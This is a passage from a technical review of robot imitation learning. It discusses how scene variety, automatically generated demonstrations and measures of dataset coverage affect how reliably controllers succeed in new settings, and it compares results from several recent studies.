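Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the shortfall by 2^(−0.683), a reduction of about 38%. Halving the shortfall takes about 2.8 times as many pairs, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 29 times as many. Lin and colleagues predict from their fit that a score of 0.99 would need 1,191 pairs, but they did not test this.

The fit uses only six points, each from one trained controller:

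| Room-object pairs | Measured shortfall | Shortfall from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The formula is wrong for one pair, where it predicts a shortfall above 1, the maximum possible. The measured points also bend away from a straight line. Going from one pair to two removed 2% of the shortfall, while going from 16 to 32 removed 62%. If that acceleration continued, a score of 0.99 would take far fewer than 1,191 pairs. But some failures may have nothing to do with unfamiliar rooms, in which case no number of rooms would bring the score to 0.99. A third constant in the formula could represent such failures, but Lin and colleagues thought six points were too few to justify one. The broad finding that more rooms and objects help is much better supported than the exponent.

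### Why more demonstrations in the same rooms helped less

Controllers trained on about 220 mouse demonstrations scored 0.15 when the demonstrations came from two pairs and 0.70 when they came from 32. Quadrupling the demonstrations from the same 32 pairs, from about 890 to 3,560, raised the score only from 0.87 to 0.92. In a separate dataset with 16 rooms and four objects in each, the mouse score was 0.66 with 800 demonstrations and 0.63 with 6,400.

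A sampling analogy suggests why. Suppose we want to estimate an average across all rooms, and we take K measurements in each of M rooms. If rooms differ from each other with variance 1 and measurements within a room also vary with variance 1, the variance of our estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{MK}$$

With 8 rooms, raising the number of recordings per room from 25 to 100 reduces the variance of the estimated average only from 0.130 to 0.126. Keeping 25 recordings per room but using 32 rooms reduces it to 0.033. Training a controller is a similar problem, although it doesn't involve estimating an average. More recordings in one room can make the controller's movements there more accurate, but they can't show which parts of the image will be different in the next room.

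The gains levelled off at roughly 50 demonstrations per pair. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many rooms as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each. They tested this on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the controllers succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of runs in new rooms. The success rate in the worst rooms was 60%, so the robot can be fairly unreliable in some rooms even when its average is near 90%.

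Thirty-two rooms were enough partly because the controller started with an image network pretrained on a large collection of other pictures. With the same pouring data, the score was 0.90 with this network and 0.03 with one trained only on the demonstrations. Some of the coverage of new rooms therefore came from outside the robot data. The tasks were also short, and Lin and colleagues suggest that more dexterous ones may need more than 50 demonstrations per scene.

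### Later results on variety

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, tested variety at an earlier stage of training. They trained one model on each of three equal-sized subsets of a collection of over a million robot recordings. They then trained all three models on the same demonstrations of four target tasks, such as folding shorts and making a sandwich. The model whose first subset had few scenes scored an average of 0.33 out of 1, the one whose subset had a few relevant tasks scored 0.36, and the one whose subset had the full variety of scenes and tasks scored 0.46. The varied subset did best even though 59% of its recordings contained skills that the target tasks needed, compared with 71% for the subset of relevant tasks.

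This agrees with Lin and colleagues that variety is more useful than repetition. Shi and colleagues also conclude that variety in scenes matters more than variety in skills, but the difference between 0.33 and 0.36 is too small, for averages over 120 runs, to establish this by itself.

These results qualify the earlier study in two ways. First, more data continued to help as long as the mix of tasks stayed broad, so the plateau for one task in a few rooms may not apply to large, mixed collections. Second, variation in speed hurt performance. People perform the same movement at different speeds, so the training data can pair nearly identical situations with quite different actions. Correcting for speed improved performance by 15%, about as much as using 2.5 times the initial training data would have.

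*The Curse of Precision* (2026) adds that wide coverage of scenes and physical precision are largely separate. For example, a robot that can recognise a socket in any kitchen could still miss it by two millimetres.

### Thousands of game levels

Recording demonstrations in even 32 rooms takes a lot of work, but software can generate unlimited game levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level's layout, artwork and enemy positions. They trained each reinforcement learner for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels per game, then tested it on new levels.

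With small training sets, the learners scored much better on training levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose as more levels were added, the opposite of the usual pattern in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues think that learning some levels helps the learners with others.

In another experiment, the learner played a fixed sequence of levels and advanced only after completing each one. It became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the order became random, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

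The contrast between 32 rooms and 10,000 levels probably has several causes. The game learners had no pretrained image network. A new level also changes the route and the dangers, while a mouse pad in a new room requires much the same movement. The game learners also learned from rewards instead of demonstrations, so the 10,000 figure does not directly apply to imitation.

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2023) tested behaviour cloning on the same games. The demonstrations came from fully trained reinforcement learning agents playing 200 levels of each game, a million recorded steps in total. On new levels, cloning did better than several offline reinforcement learning methods but worse than online reinforcement learning. This was still true when half the data came from an agent half as good as the expert.

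When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with expert data, cloning and the other offline methods matched the learner that practised in the game, in most of the games tested. The offline methods could therefore usually copy the expert, and much of their difficulty came from the variety of levels. Training on more varied data significantly improved all the offline methods' results on new levels, but training on more data without added variety did not.

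The quality of demonstrations may matter less than their variety. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) saved demonstrations at three stages of a learner's training, so some came from a much weaker player. They used behaviour cloning on them before or during reinforcement learning. In two Procgen games, demonstrations from more levels helped more than better demonstrations did. In MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid puzzles, about 1,000 levels were enough for good performance on new ones. Because these learners also used reinforcement learning, they could correct errors that cloning alone would have kept.

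### Finding the way through unfamiliar buildings

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compares cloning with reinforcement learning in simulated buildings. The controller receives camera images and the direction and distance of its goal. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop. The cloned controller learned from the shortest paths between 2,000 pairs of start and goal positions in each of four buildings. The reinforcement learner trained on the same pairs, with a reward for getting closer to the goal.

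Song measured how often each controller arrived and how direct its route was. The second measure, success weighted by path length, is

$$\text{SPL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,l_i)}$$

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the path taken. A controller that reaches a goal 10 m away by a 12.5 m route gets 0.8 for that run.

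On pairs from its training data, the cloned controller scored about 96% on both measures, and its SPL was 13 points higher than the reinforcement learner's. The reinforcement learner did better on new pairs in the same four buildings, where it succeeded 96.75% of the time, and in 14 buildings that neither controller had seen.

Adding the shortest paths for another 2,000 pairs per building almost eliminated the gap in SPL, both for new pairs and in new buildings, but the cloned controller still reached the goal much less often. This improvement seems unlike the plateau that Lin and colleagues found, perhaps because each new path shows another part of the building, while another mouse demonstration in the same room mostly repeats the same view.

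The cloned controller's SPL equaled its success rate, so whenever it reached the goal, it had taken essentially the shortest route. Frequent recoveries from wrong turns would have made some successful routes longer and lowered SPL below the success rate. The controller therefore seems to have rarely recovered from a wrong turn, as we would expect from a dataset that contains none.

Song's explanation is that poor actions provide useful experience. A learner that sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall has failed, but it has learned a route to the hall. It can later join pieces of such failed runs into a path it has never followed as a whole. A controller cloned from shortest paths learns only what those paths have in common. Song argues that it would therefore succeed less often than the other learner, even with unlimited shortest-path demonstrations.

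The results fit this explanation but don't isolate it, because the reinforcement learner also received a reward calculated from the building's map at every step and practised in the states that its own errors led to. According to the paper's equations, it judged an action by the total reward that followed in the same run, which does not by itself combine parts of different runs. DAgger would allow a better test, because the path planner can compute the shortest route from anywhere in the building and could therefore supply the correct action wherever the cloned controller goes wrong. If the cloned controller then matched the reinforcement learner, its original data would have lacked off-nominal states with good labels rather than poor actions as such. Song recommends including noisy and suboptimal paths in imitation data but did not try it, and the experiments with flawed recordings showed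 that simply mixing in such paths can make a controller worse.

Song also compared training on one building with training on all four. After training on four, both controllers did better in new buildings. In the training buildings they did worse on both new and familiar pairs of start and goal positions, and the cloned controller's performance dropped more. Song suspects that the examples conflict because similar start and goal positions require different routes in different buildings. A larger network might be able to learn the different routes.

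### Fifty human demonstrations against fifty of the robot's own runs

Objects can also move within a familiar scene. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on a single demonstration of a simulated task. They then trained a small additional network by trial and error to correct π0.5's actions. They compared the resulting controller with a version of π0.5 trained to imitate 50 human demonstrations.

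The two had similar success rates with the objects in their usual places. Kowshik and colleagues then moved and slightly rotated the objects in three tasks. The table gives the average success rates, from 50 runs per task with each of three training seeds:

| Objects moved by up to | One demonstration | One demonstration, then practice | 50 human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10.4% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
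| 10 cm | 6.4% | 35.6% | 63.3% |
| 20 cm | 2.2% | 14.2% | 24.7% |

Practice helped a lot, but the 50 demonstrations gave more robustness on average. To check whether the small correcting network was limiting robustness, Kowshik and colleagues cloned 50 successful runs from the practised controller into π0.5. The cloned controller was even less robust than the practised one. Both sets had 50 recordings, all successful, so neither quantity nor success rate explains why the human demonstrations gave more robustness. A plot of the visited states shows that the human demonstrations covered a much wider region, while the practised controller stayed close to the one demonstration it had started from.

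Coverage is therefore a plausible explanation, but Kowshik and colleagues say that differences between how people and the trained controller move may also have contributed. In one task, putting a bowl in a drawer, the result went against the average, and the practised controller did better than the one with 50 demonstrations at every distance, for example 70.0% against 45.3% at 10 cm.

A follow-up experiment supports the coverage explanation more directly. On the other two tasks, Kowshik and colleagues continued the practice with the objects moved by up to 5 cm, then 10 cm, then 20 cm, increasing the distance once the controller succeeded more than 60% of the time. With no new demonstrations, average success at 10 cm rose from 18.3% to 52.0%, compared with 72.3% for the 50 demonstrations. Most of the gain came from the task of putting two coffee pots on a stove, where success rose from 22.7%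 to 75.3%. No comparison controller practised for the same time with the objects in their usual places, so the extra practice may also have helped in other ways.

### Changing mass and gravity

Recording demonstrations in more rooms varies what the robot sees, but it does not prepare a controller for a heavier load or different gravity, which change the effects of the robot's actions. Two scenes can look identical and still require different forces.

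We can see the problem in a version of the earlier one-dimensional system:

$$x(t+1)=1.1\,x(t)+b\,u(t)$$

The effect of a given push is b, which is smaller for a heavier robot. Suppose b can be 0.5, 1 or 2, and each value has its own expert that halves any deviation at every step. The experts' rules are then u = −1.2x, −0.6x and −0.3x. A controller that copies the heavy robot's expert is unstable on the light robot, because it multiplies a deviation by 1.1 − 2.4 = −1.3 at each step. A controller trained on all three experts by least squares, with equally spread data, learns their average, u = −0.7x. It multiplies deviations by 0.75, 0.4 and −0.3, so they shrink in every case, though on the heavy robot they shrink more slowly than under its own expert. Averaging works here because one rule can stabilise all three systems, which won't always be possible.

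Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, tested simulated robots under different gravity or mass settings. The robots practised in the simulator while a second network compared their behaviour with an expert's. When the demonstrations and the practice both used a single gravity or mass setting, performance fell severely as the test setting moved away from it.

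Chae and colleagues then used demonstrations from experts at several settings, such as 50%, 100% and 150% of normal gravity. If the learner still practised only at normal gravity, its robustness improved but remained unsatisfactory. Their full method has it practise at all the sampled settings and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\sum_{j}\lambda_j(s)\,D\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_E^{\,j}(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

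where π is the learner, π_E^j is the expert for setting j, D measures how much their choices of action differ, and the weights λ determine how closely to follow each expert in a given state. As in DAgger, the states s come from the learner's own runs. This version was significantly more robust than the standard methods, including at settings between the sampled ones. Varied demonstrations were therefore only part of the solution, because the learner also had to experience what its own actions did under each kind of physics.

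## Comparisons of methods that generate demonstrations automatically

Recording varied demonstrations by hand is slow, so several groups have written programs that turn a few recordings into thousands. In the spacecraft studies, a correct flight could be computed from equations of motion, but for a robot that handles objects, a program usually has to try a motion in a simulator and check whether the motion completed the task.

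### Moving a demonstration to a new place

Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, generated over 50,000 demonstrations for 18 tasks from about 200 human ones. Their method has five steps:

1. A person records about ten demonstrations, and a program cuts each one into segments in which the arm works on a single object. Making coffee might have one segment for grasping the pod and another for inserting it into the machine.
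2. The simulator places the objects at random.
3. The program picks a recorded segment for the first object, then shifts and turns it so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the object as before.
4. The arm moves in a straight line to the start of this new path and then replays it. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for each remaining segment, with the objects left where they are.
5. If the attempt completes the task, it joins the training set. Otherwise the program discards it.

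If O and O′ describe the object's position and orientation in the old and new scenes, and T_t describes the gripper's at time t in the recording, the new gripper path is

$$T'_t = O'\,O^{-1}\,T_t$$

Suppose the gripper was 10 cm to the left of a mug in an overhead view. If the mug moves and turns 90 degrees anticlockwise, the gripper's new position is 10 cm below the mug in that view, so it approaches the same side of the mug.

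On a threading task with a needle and a tripod, controllers trained on ten human demonstrations succeeded 19.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for controllers trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations. Replaying the ten demonstrations with noise from their original placements gave 74.0%, so much of the gain did not require new placements. When both objects could start anywhere in a larger area, success was 60.7%, although the tripod was always in the same place in the human recordings. In most comparisons, 200 demonstrations generated from ten human ones were about as useful as 200 human ones.

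Results on a real arm were weaker. Controllers trained on generated data succeeded in 36% of stacking runs and 14% of coffee runs. Controllers trained on only the ten source demonstrations never succeeded, even in the smaller area where people had recorded those demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the long straight movements they used for safety on the real arm were hard to imitate.

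MimicGen covers new object placements, but it copies every grasp and insertion from a human demonstration. The replay doesn't react to mistakes. If the arm drops the coffee pod, it continues with an empty gripper, and the program discards the failed attempt. The data therefore contains few recoveries.

### Adding deviations that still succeed

PGDG is designed to supply those recoveries. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, relocate a single demonstration in the same way as MimicGen, then make random, smooth changes to its actions. A physics simulator runs each altered plan, and the program keeps those that still complete the task. It measures how far each run strayed from the demonstration by

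$$d_{\text{peak}}=\max_t\,\min_j\,\lVert \psi(s_t)-\psi(s^E_j)\rVert$$

where s_t is a state in the new run, s^E_j is a state in the demonstration, and ψ picks out the variables that matter for the task. Runs score highest if they stay between an inner and an outer limit, far enough from the demonstration to add something new but close enough to recover. The program removes near-duplicates, then samples more plans around the best ones. After five rounds, it takes the states furthest from the demonstration and searches for short corrections, checking each by continuing the task to the end.

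PGDG sets both limits from the distances in successful runs, so the outer limit depends on which deviations the random plans happened to recover from, whereas the tube for the drone came from an assumed limit on disturbances. PGDG also stores the actions the simulator executed as labels, including those that caused the deviation, and its final search replaces only some of them. Noise injection avoids this problem by storing the expert's intended action.

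Dai and colleagues tested PGDG on four two-armed tasks. In the most timing-sensitive task, flipping a cardboard box, success over 40 simulated runs rose from 38% with relocated demonstrations to 93% with PGDG. On the real robot, success rose from 35% to 82%. Success on the other three tasks rose by 22 to 33 percentage points in simulation. They caution that the method stays close to the original demonstration and isn't designed to find a new way of doing the task.

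Some tasks may not need specially generated recoveries. In *Velocity Field Based Data Augmentation for Corrective Imitation Learning*, Ma, Auddy and Toussaint added 500 generated recoveries to 200 simulated demonstrations of lifting a cube. When the cube jumped to a new position late in a run, one type of controller succeeded 60% of the time with the recoveries, 30% without them, and 90% when trained instead on 700 ordinary demonstrations from random starting positions. A simpler network did about equally well with either kind of added data.

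### Rewarding different ways to succeed

*DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a reinforcement learner to find its own ways of doing a task, then uses its successful runs as demonstrations. Training begins from states near the ends of 20 human demonstrations, where success is easy, and moves to earlier states as the learner improves.

An ordinary reinforcement learner tends to find one reliable solution and repeat it. To encourage others, DiscoDemo draws a random vector z of three numbers at the start of each run and uses the reward

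$$r_t=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,y\,\bigl\langle \phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t),\,z\bigr\rangle$$

minus a penalty for unwanted contact. The learned function φ turns each state into three numbers, so the last term is large when the run moves in the direction of z on this three-dimensional map. Different values of z therefore reward different movements. The factor y is 1 if the run completes the task and 0 if it fails, so the learner gets no reward for finding new ways to fail. When Park and colleagues removed this condition, the learner did not learn the task.

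They compared data sources on four tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, stacking a cube and inserting two shapes of peg. Each generated source supplied 3,000 successful demonstrations, and they trained π0.5 on each with the same settings. This final controller sees camera images and joint readings, but not z or the exact object positions. They trained it three times per source and ran each version 50 times per task in simulation. On the real robot, they ran one of the three versions 20 times per task, without further training. Each cell gives the success rate in simulation, then on the robot, in percent:

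| Data source | Banana | Cube | Round peg | Other peg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human demonstrations | 1 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Scripted motion planner | 1 / 20 | 3 / 0 | 6 / 40 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 16 |
| MimicGen | 41 / 0 | 49 / 50 | 31 / 25 | 35 / 20 | 39 / 24 |
| PGDG, perturbation stage | 27 / 0 | 42 / 50 | 15 / 30 | 31 / 20 | 29 / 25 |
| PLD | 20 / 5 | 37 / 30 | 28 / 15 | 8 / 5 | 23 / 14 |
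| ExpertGen | 5 / 30 | 35 / 30 | 34 / 5 | 36 / 5 | 28 / 18 |
| DiscoDemo with α = 0 | 73 / 45 | 29 / 35 | 39 / 45 | 21 / 30 | 40 / 39 |
| DiscoDemo | 85 / 90 | 57 / 75 | 61 / 80 | 45 / 65 | 62 / 78 |

PLD and ExpertGen also use reinforcement learning, but they adjust the behaviour of an existing π0.5 controller.

DiscoDemo's average success rate was 62% in simulation and 78% on the robot. The next-best method in both settings was the same learner without the reward for variety, which averaged 40% and 39%. This comparison is the most informative because only that reward differs. On the robot, the totals were 62 and 31 successes in 80 runs each, a gap too large to be chance variation between runs, though retraining could change both figures. DiscoDemo's advantage over other sources of demonstrations is less clear on some tasks. In simulated cube stacking, for example, the 8-point gap between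 MimicGen and DiscoDemo was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 11 points for MimicGen and 13 for DiscoDemo.

The other methods are harder to judge because Park and colleagues built their own versions of them. Their version of PGDG included only the perturbation stage, without the final search for corrections, and its data covered fewer distinct scenes than MimicGen's. They gave PLD's learner exact positions because the original image-based learner did not learn within their computing budget, and they changed ExpertGen's training algorithm. The 30-second time limit may also have hurt MimicGen, whose controllers averaged 21.5 seconds on successful banana runs in simulation, compared with 9.3 seconds for DiscoDemo's.

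Increasing α made the paths more varied, but success was highest at an intermediate value. Adding corrections through DAgger or noise injection further improved the DiscoDemo controllers, so training on several ways to succeed did not replace training on how to recover from errors.

### One way of moving, in many places

*OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) got excellent results with less varied motion. It divides one successful demonstration into segments around objects, and a reinforcement learner decides when each segment ends and how to shift and turn it. The learner is rewarded only for completing the task. Within a segment, the motion doesn't react to errors.

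Qian and colleagues compared OneDemo's data with published data from DexMimicGen, which extends MimicGen to two arms, on nine simulated tasks. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, a recurrent network trained from scratch averaged 99.6% on OneDemo's data, compared with a published 76.3% on DexMimicGen's. The two datasets covered almost the same range of object placements, with an average ratio of 1.003, but the gripper's path relative to the objects varied less in OneDemo's data on all nine tasks. Qian and colleagues suggest that this consistency made the data easier to learn.

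Consistency is a plausible explanation, but the comparison does not isolate it. Qian and colleagues trained on absolute gripper positions and left the other settings unchanged, so the action format may explain part of the gap. Their measure of placement coverage is also coarse. It takes the range that contains 95% of the values for each coordinate of each object, so it can't reveal missing combinations of values or a gap in the middle of the range. OneDemo succeeded in 98.4% of its generation attempts, so it discarded very few placements, which may have given it more even coverage within the same range.

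### Does varied motion help or hurt?

Varied motion helped in DiscoDemo, whereas consistency seems to have helped in OneDemo. Differences in the starting data may explain this. Without its extra reward, DiscoDemo's learner repeated a narrow set of paths. DexMimicGen draws on several human demonstrations, and OneDemo removed some of their variety. Adding variety in the first case and removing it in the second could both have moved the data towards a useful intermediate amount.

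*Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how the amount of variety in demonstrations affects success. A planning program sent a simulated arm to its target through a random point on a circle, and a larger circle made the paths more varied. For controllers trained from scratch, success often rose and then fell as the circle grew. The best amount of variety was lower with more demonstrations. On a real arm, cube stacking followed the same pattern, but success on two easier tasks fell steadily as variety increased.

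The type of learner doesn't explain why the studies disagree about whether variety in demonstrations helps. Luo and colleagues argue that pretrained controllers need less variety, yet the pretrained π0.5 benefited from it in DiscoDemo's tests. OneDemo's consistent data also worked well for a network trained from scratch. Luo and colleagues found that π0.5's success at simulated cube stacking fell roughly steadily as variety increased, but in DiscoDemo's version of the task, the reward for variety raised π0.5's success from 29% to 57%.

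The kind of variation may matter more than the amount. Luo and colleagues' planner added detours in directions unrelated to the scene. DiscoDemo's learner reacts to the current state at every step, so an unusual run also shows how to finish the task from an unusual position. Neither experiment tested this explanation. It is also easy to explain the results afterwards by saying that a moderate amount of variation is best, because the three papers measured variation differently and we can't place their datasets on one scale.

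Varied motion is necessary when different scenes require different actions. On two other tasks, Qian and colleagues needed one source demonstration for each arm, because the choice of arm depended on the placement. A controller can learn that choice from the image, but if a demonstrator chose at random between two equally good routes, the controller can't predict which one and has to represent both without blending them.

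Researchers could settle the question by training both kinds of controller on both kinds of data for the same tasks, then pushing the robot off course during testing. OneDemo's 99.6% comes from tests without such disturbances, so it provides little evidence about recovery.

### Changing the scene on a real table

*WorldAug* (Kabir, He and colleagues, 2026) generates data without a simulator. One robot arm puts an object on a mat, then returns it to a new starting position. Between runs, a mobile robot adds or moves other objects on the table. The arm also makes small deliberate errors as it approaches the object, so that the recordings include corrections.

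A person demonstrated the task once for each of eight objects, and the robots then recorded 480 more runs. Kabir and colleagues trained π0.5 and MT-ACT, a controller trained from scratch, and tested both with the target object in varied positions. These are success rates over 24 runs:

| Training data | π0.5, target only | π0.5, 11 other objects | MT-ACT, target only | MT-ACT, 11 other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
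| 16 human demonstrations | 8% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 184 robot runs, target only | 46% | Not tested | 33% | Not tested |
| 480 robot runs, including other objects | 96% | 67% | 46% | 29% |

The robots produced useful data with little human work, but the largest dataset was also 30 times the size of the human one. Kabir and colleagues note that they did not separate the effects of size and variety, or measure what the deliberate errors contributed. More data with the target alone might have produced much of the improvement.

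The best controller still confused objects of the same colour. With six other objects on the table and the target in varied positions, it succeeded in 72% of runs when the other objects shared only the target's shape, and in 17% when they shared only its colour.

### What the success check removes

Discarding failed attempts can leave difficult scenes out of the data. Suppose that 20% of scenes are difficult, and a generator succeeds in 10% of those and 90% of the rest. Difficult scenes then make up about 2.7% of the successful runs instead of 20%. The problem can grow as researchers widen coverage. *DemoHLM* (2025) reports that its generator for humanoid robots succeeded less often when objects and robots started in a larger area, but that the wider data made controllers more robust.

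Mandlekar and colleagues checked MimicGen's data by dividing the range of each placement variable into three parts and counting the combinations of parts with at least one demonstration. The data covered 98.8% of combinations on one coffee task but only 43.5% on one assembly task. Low coverage doesn't always indicate bias. The threading task has six placement variables, which give 729 combinations, and even 1,000 placements drawn evenly at random would cover only about 75% of them, close to the 71% in the generated data. *MESA* (2026) also found only minor bias in MimicGen data for one-armed tasks, with each region's share differing from an even spread by at most about 15%.

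The comparisons between generators match the number of successful demonstrations but not their difficulty. A generator that fails in awkward placements can still reach 3,000 successes on easier ones. Some of DiscoDemo's advantage over MimicGen could therefore come from which scenes each could solve rather than from how the arm moved. Park and colleagues also discarded successful runs with too much force or unwanted contact. Only about half of the successes passed this check in the two tasks for which they report figures. A run in which the arm jammed a peg and then freed it might fail the check, even though it contains a useful recovery.

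These comparisons also can't show whether a controller could learn to recover from the states that the filter removed. An attempt may fail because recovery was impossible or because the generator did not find a solution, and the filter removes both kinds of attempt. *DreamVLA* (2026) partly addresses this problem by starting with successful runs and then adding an expert's successful recoveries from the trained controller's failures. Researchers could measure the effect of filtering more directly by saving the states where each generator failed, checking which ones a stronger expert could recover from, and testing the trained controllers from those states.

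## Measures of dataset coverage and how well they predict success

The generated datasets in the previous section contained equal numbers of demonstrations, but the controllers trained on them had very different success rates. A good measure of coverage would have predicted which dataset was better. To be useful, a measure must be computable before deployment and must predict closed-loop success better than two figures researchers already have, the number of demonstrations and the validation loss (the training loss computed on held-out demonstrations).

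### What validation loss adds to the number of demonstrations

Cowling's real-arm trials directly test these two figures. He trained each kind of controller several times, on 12 to 200 demonstrations, and compared its action error on 25 held-out demonstrations with its success on the arm. This table uses rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree exactly, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. If error predicts success, the correlation should be negative.

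| Controller | Error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among versions trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start kept | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The middle column comes from simulated results in which only the number of demonstrations affected success. It nearly matches the measured correlations, so knowing the error added almost nothing to predictions based on the number of demonstrations. The last column is harder to interpret because most versions had only ten runs, which leaves their success rates uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. But some differences were too large to be noise. Four SmolVLA controllers trained on the same 200 demonstrations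 moved the arm from its rest pose in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, although their errors differed by only about 1%.

Held-out error predicted success better among runs in which the arm started moving. In those runs, its correlation with SmolVLA's success was −0.81. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost the same held-out error and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the runs in which the arm started moving. Over all runs, they succeeded 38% and 73% of the time, and almost all of that gap came from runs in which SmolVLA never started moving the arm.

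Validation loss can be more misleading than action error. SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy generate actions by gradually removing noise, and their loss measures how well they remove noise from a corrupted demonstration at every noise level. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended each run a tenth of the way through.

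### Distance to the nearest demonstration

The most direct measure of coverage is the distance from a test situation x to the closest training situation:

$$d(x)=\min_i \lVert x-x_i\rVert$$

This distance distinguishes a slight drift from a large one, unlike the density ratio from the mathematical results. For Cowling's green ball, it fell from 19 mm to 5 mm as the training set grew.

Most of that fall follows from the larger number of demonstrations. If people place balls at random on a flat board, the typical distance to the nearest ball shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Going from 12 to 200 demonstrations would reduce that distance from 19 mm to about 4.7 mm. For a situation described by six variables, the distance shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/6), so the same increase would reduce it by about 37%.

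Distance can improve on the count as a predictor only if it predicts which positions are harder for the same controller. Of the ten positions Cowling tested, the two hardest, with success rates of 22% and 25%, were 60 mm and 38 mm from the nearest ball in the 12-demonstration set. The easiest, at 45%, was 9 mm away. Across all ten, the rank correlation between distance and success was −0.63 (p = 0.053).

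When Cowling compared positions separately for each number of demonstrations, the average correlation was only −0.26 (p = 0.08). It was −0.53 with 12 demonstrations and +0.15 with 200, by which point every position had a training example within about 11 mm. Distance may therefore matter mainly when the gaps between training examples are large. Ten positions are too few to be sure, especially since the ball in the hardest position was partly outside the camera's view.

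### Scores for the spread of a dataset

Distance requires a list of test situations. A diversity score needs only the dataset, because it measures how much the demonstrations differ from each other. Park and colleagues used the Vendi score to compare the data from DiscoDemo, their reinforcement-learning generator, with data from six other generators. For m demonstrations, let K be a table of similarities, with 1 for identical demonstrations and values near 0 for very different ones. If λ₁, …, λₘ are the eigenvalues of K/m, the score is

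$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

We can read this score as the effective number of distinct demonstrations. Four identical demonstrations score 1, and four completely different ones score 4. Two identical pairs score 2, but three copies of one demonstration plus a different one score about 1.75, because the score is higher when distinct demonstrations appear equally often.

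To compare whole runs, Park and colleagues recorded the positions and orientations of the object and the gripper, stretched each run to 64 time steps, and summarised its shape with 112 numbers. They then computed two scores. "Coverage" uses demonstrations from the whole dataset, with its varied starting positions. "Diversity" uses successful runs from a single starting position. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the success of π0.5 after training on the data:

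| Task | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Cube | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Round peg | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Other peg | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Average over tasks | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The datasets were all the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain these correlations, which makes this a better test than most. The results also suggest that covering many starting positions matters more than having many ways to succeed from one of them. But there were only seven datasets, and unrelated rankings of seven items would produce a correlation of 0.50 or stronger, in either direction, about 27% of the time. Park and colleagues also call the individual figures noisy. On the cube task, their version of PGDG scored higher than DiscoDemo on both measures, yet its data led to a lower success rate.

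*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same score to choose demonstrations. Its similarity measure, the signature kernel, compares the shape and order of movements but not their speed. Its selection method, FAKTUAL, repeatedly adds the demonstration that most increases the entropy (the logarithm of the Vendi score). It then fills part of the subset using a related measure that favours unusual demonstrations.

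The reported correlations between entropy and success in simulation range from 0.74 to 1.00, but the subsets also differed in size. Adding demonstrations usually raises both entropy and success, so the number of demonstrations could produce a high correlation by itself.

Comparing FAKTUAL with random subsets of the same size avoids this problem. FAKTUAL did clearly better than random selection at moving a can, especially when the demonstrators were skilled. At placing a square nut on a peg, the two methods were indistinguishable with few demonstrations, and FAKTUAL had at most a small advantage with more. On a harder two-armed task, FAKTUAL was level with or slightly worse than random selection when the subset was small. Sirigiri and colleagues suggest that hard tasks need several similar demonstrations of each behaviour, which selecting for variety tends to remove.

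FAKTUAL also did worse than most methods that use test runs or information about demonstration quality. But it needs neither, so it takes very little computation.

### The objection that states are only half of the data

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) argues that measures of state coverage leave out the consistency of the expert's actions. If an expert acts differently each time in the same situation, a controller may be unable to learn the behaviour from a few examples. Collecting more varied states can make the controller worse if it also makes the actions less consistent.

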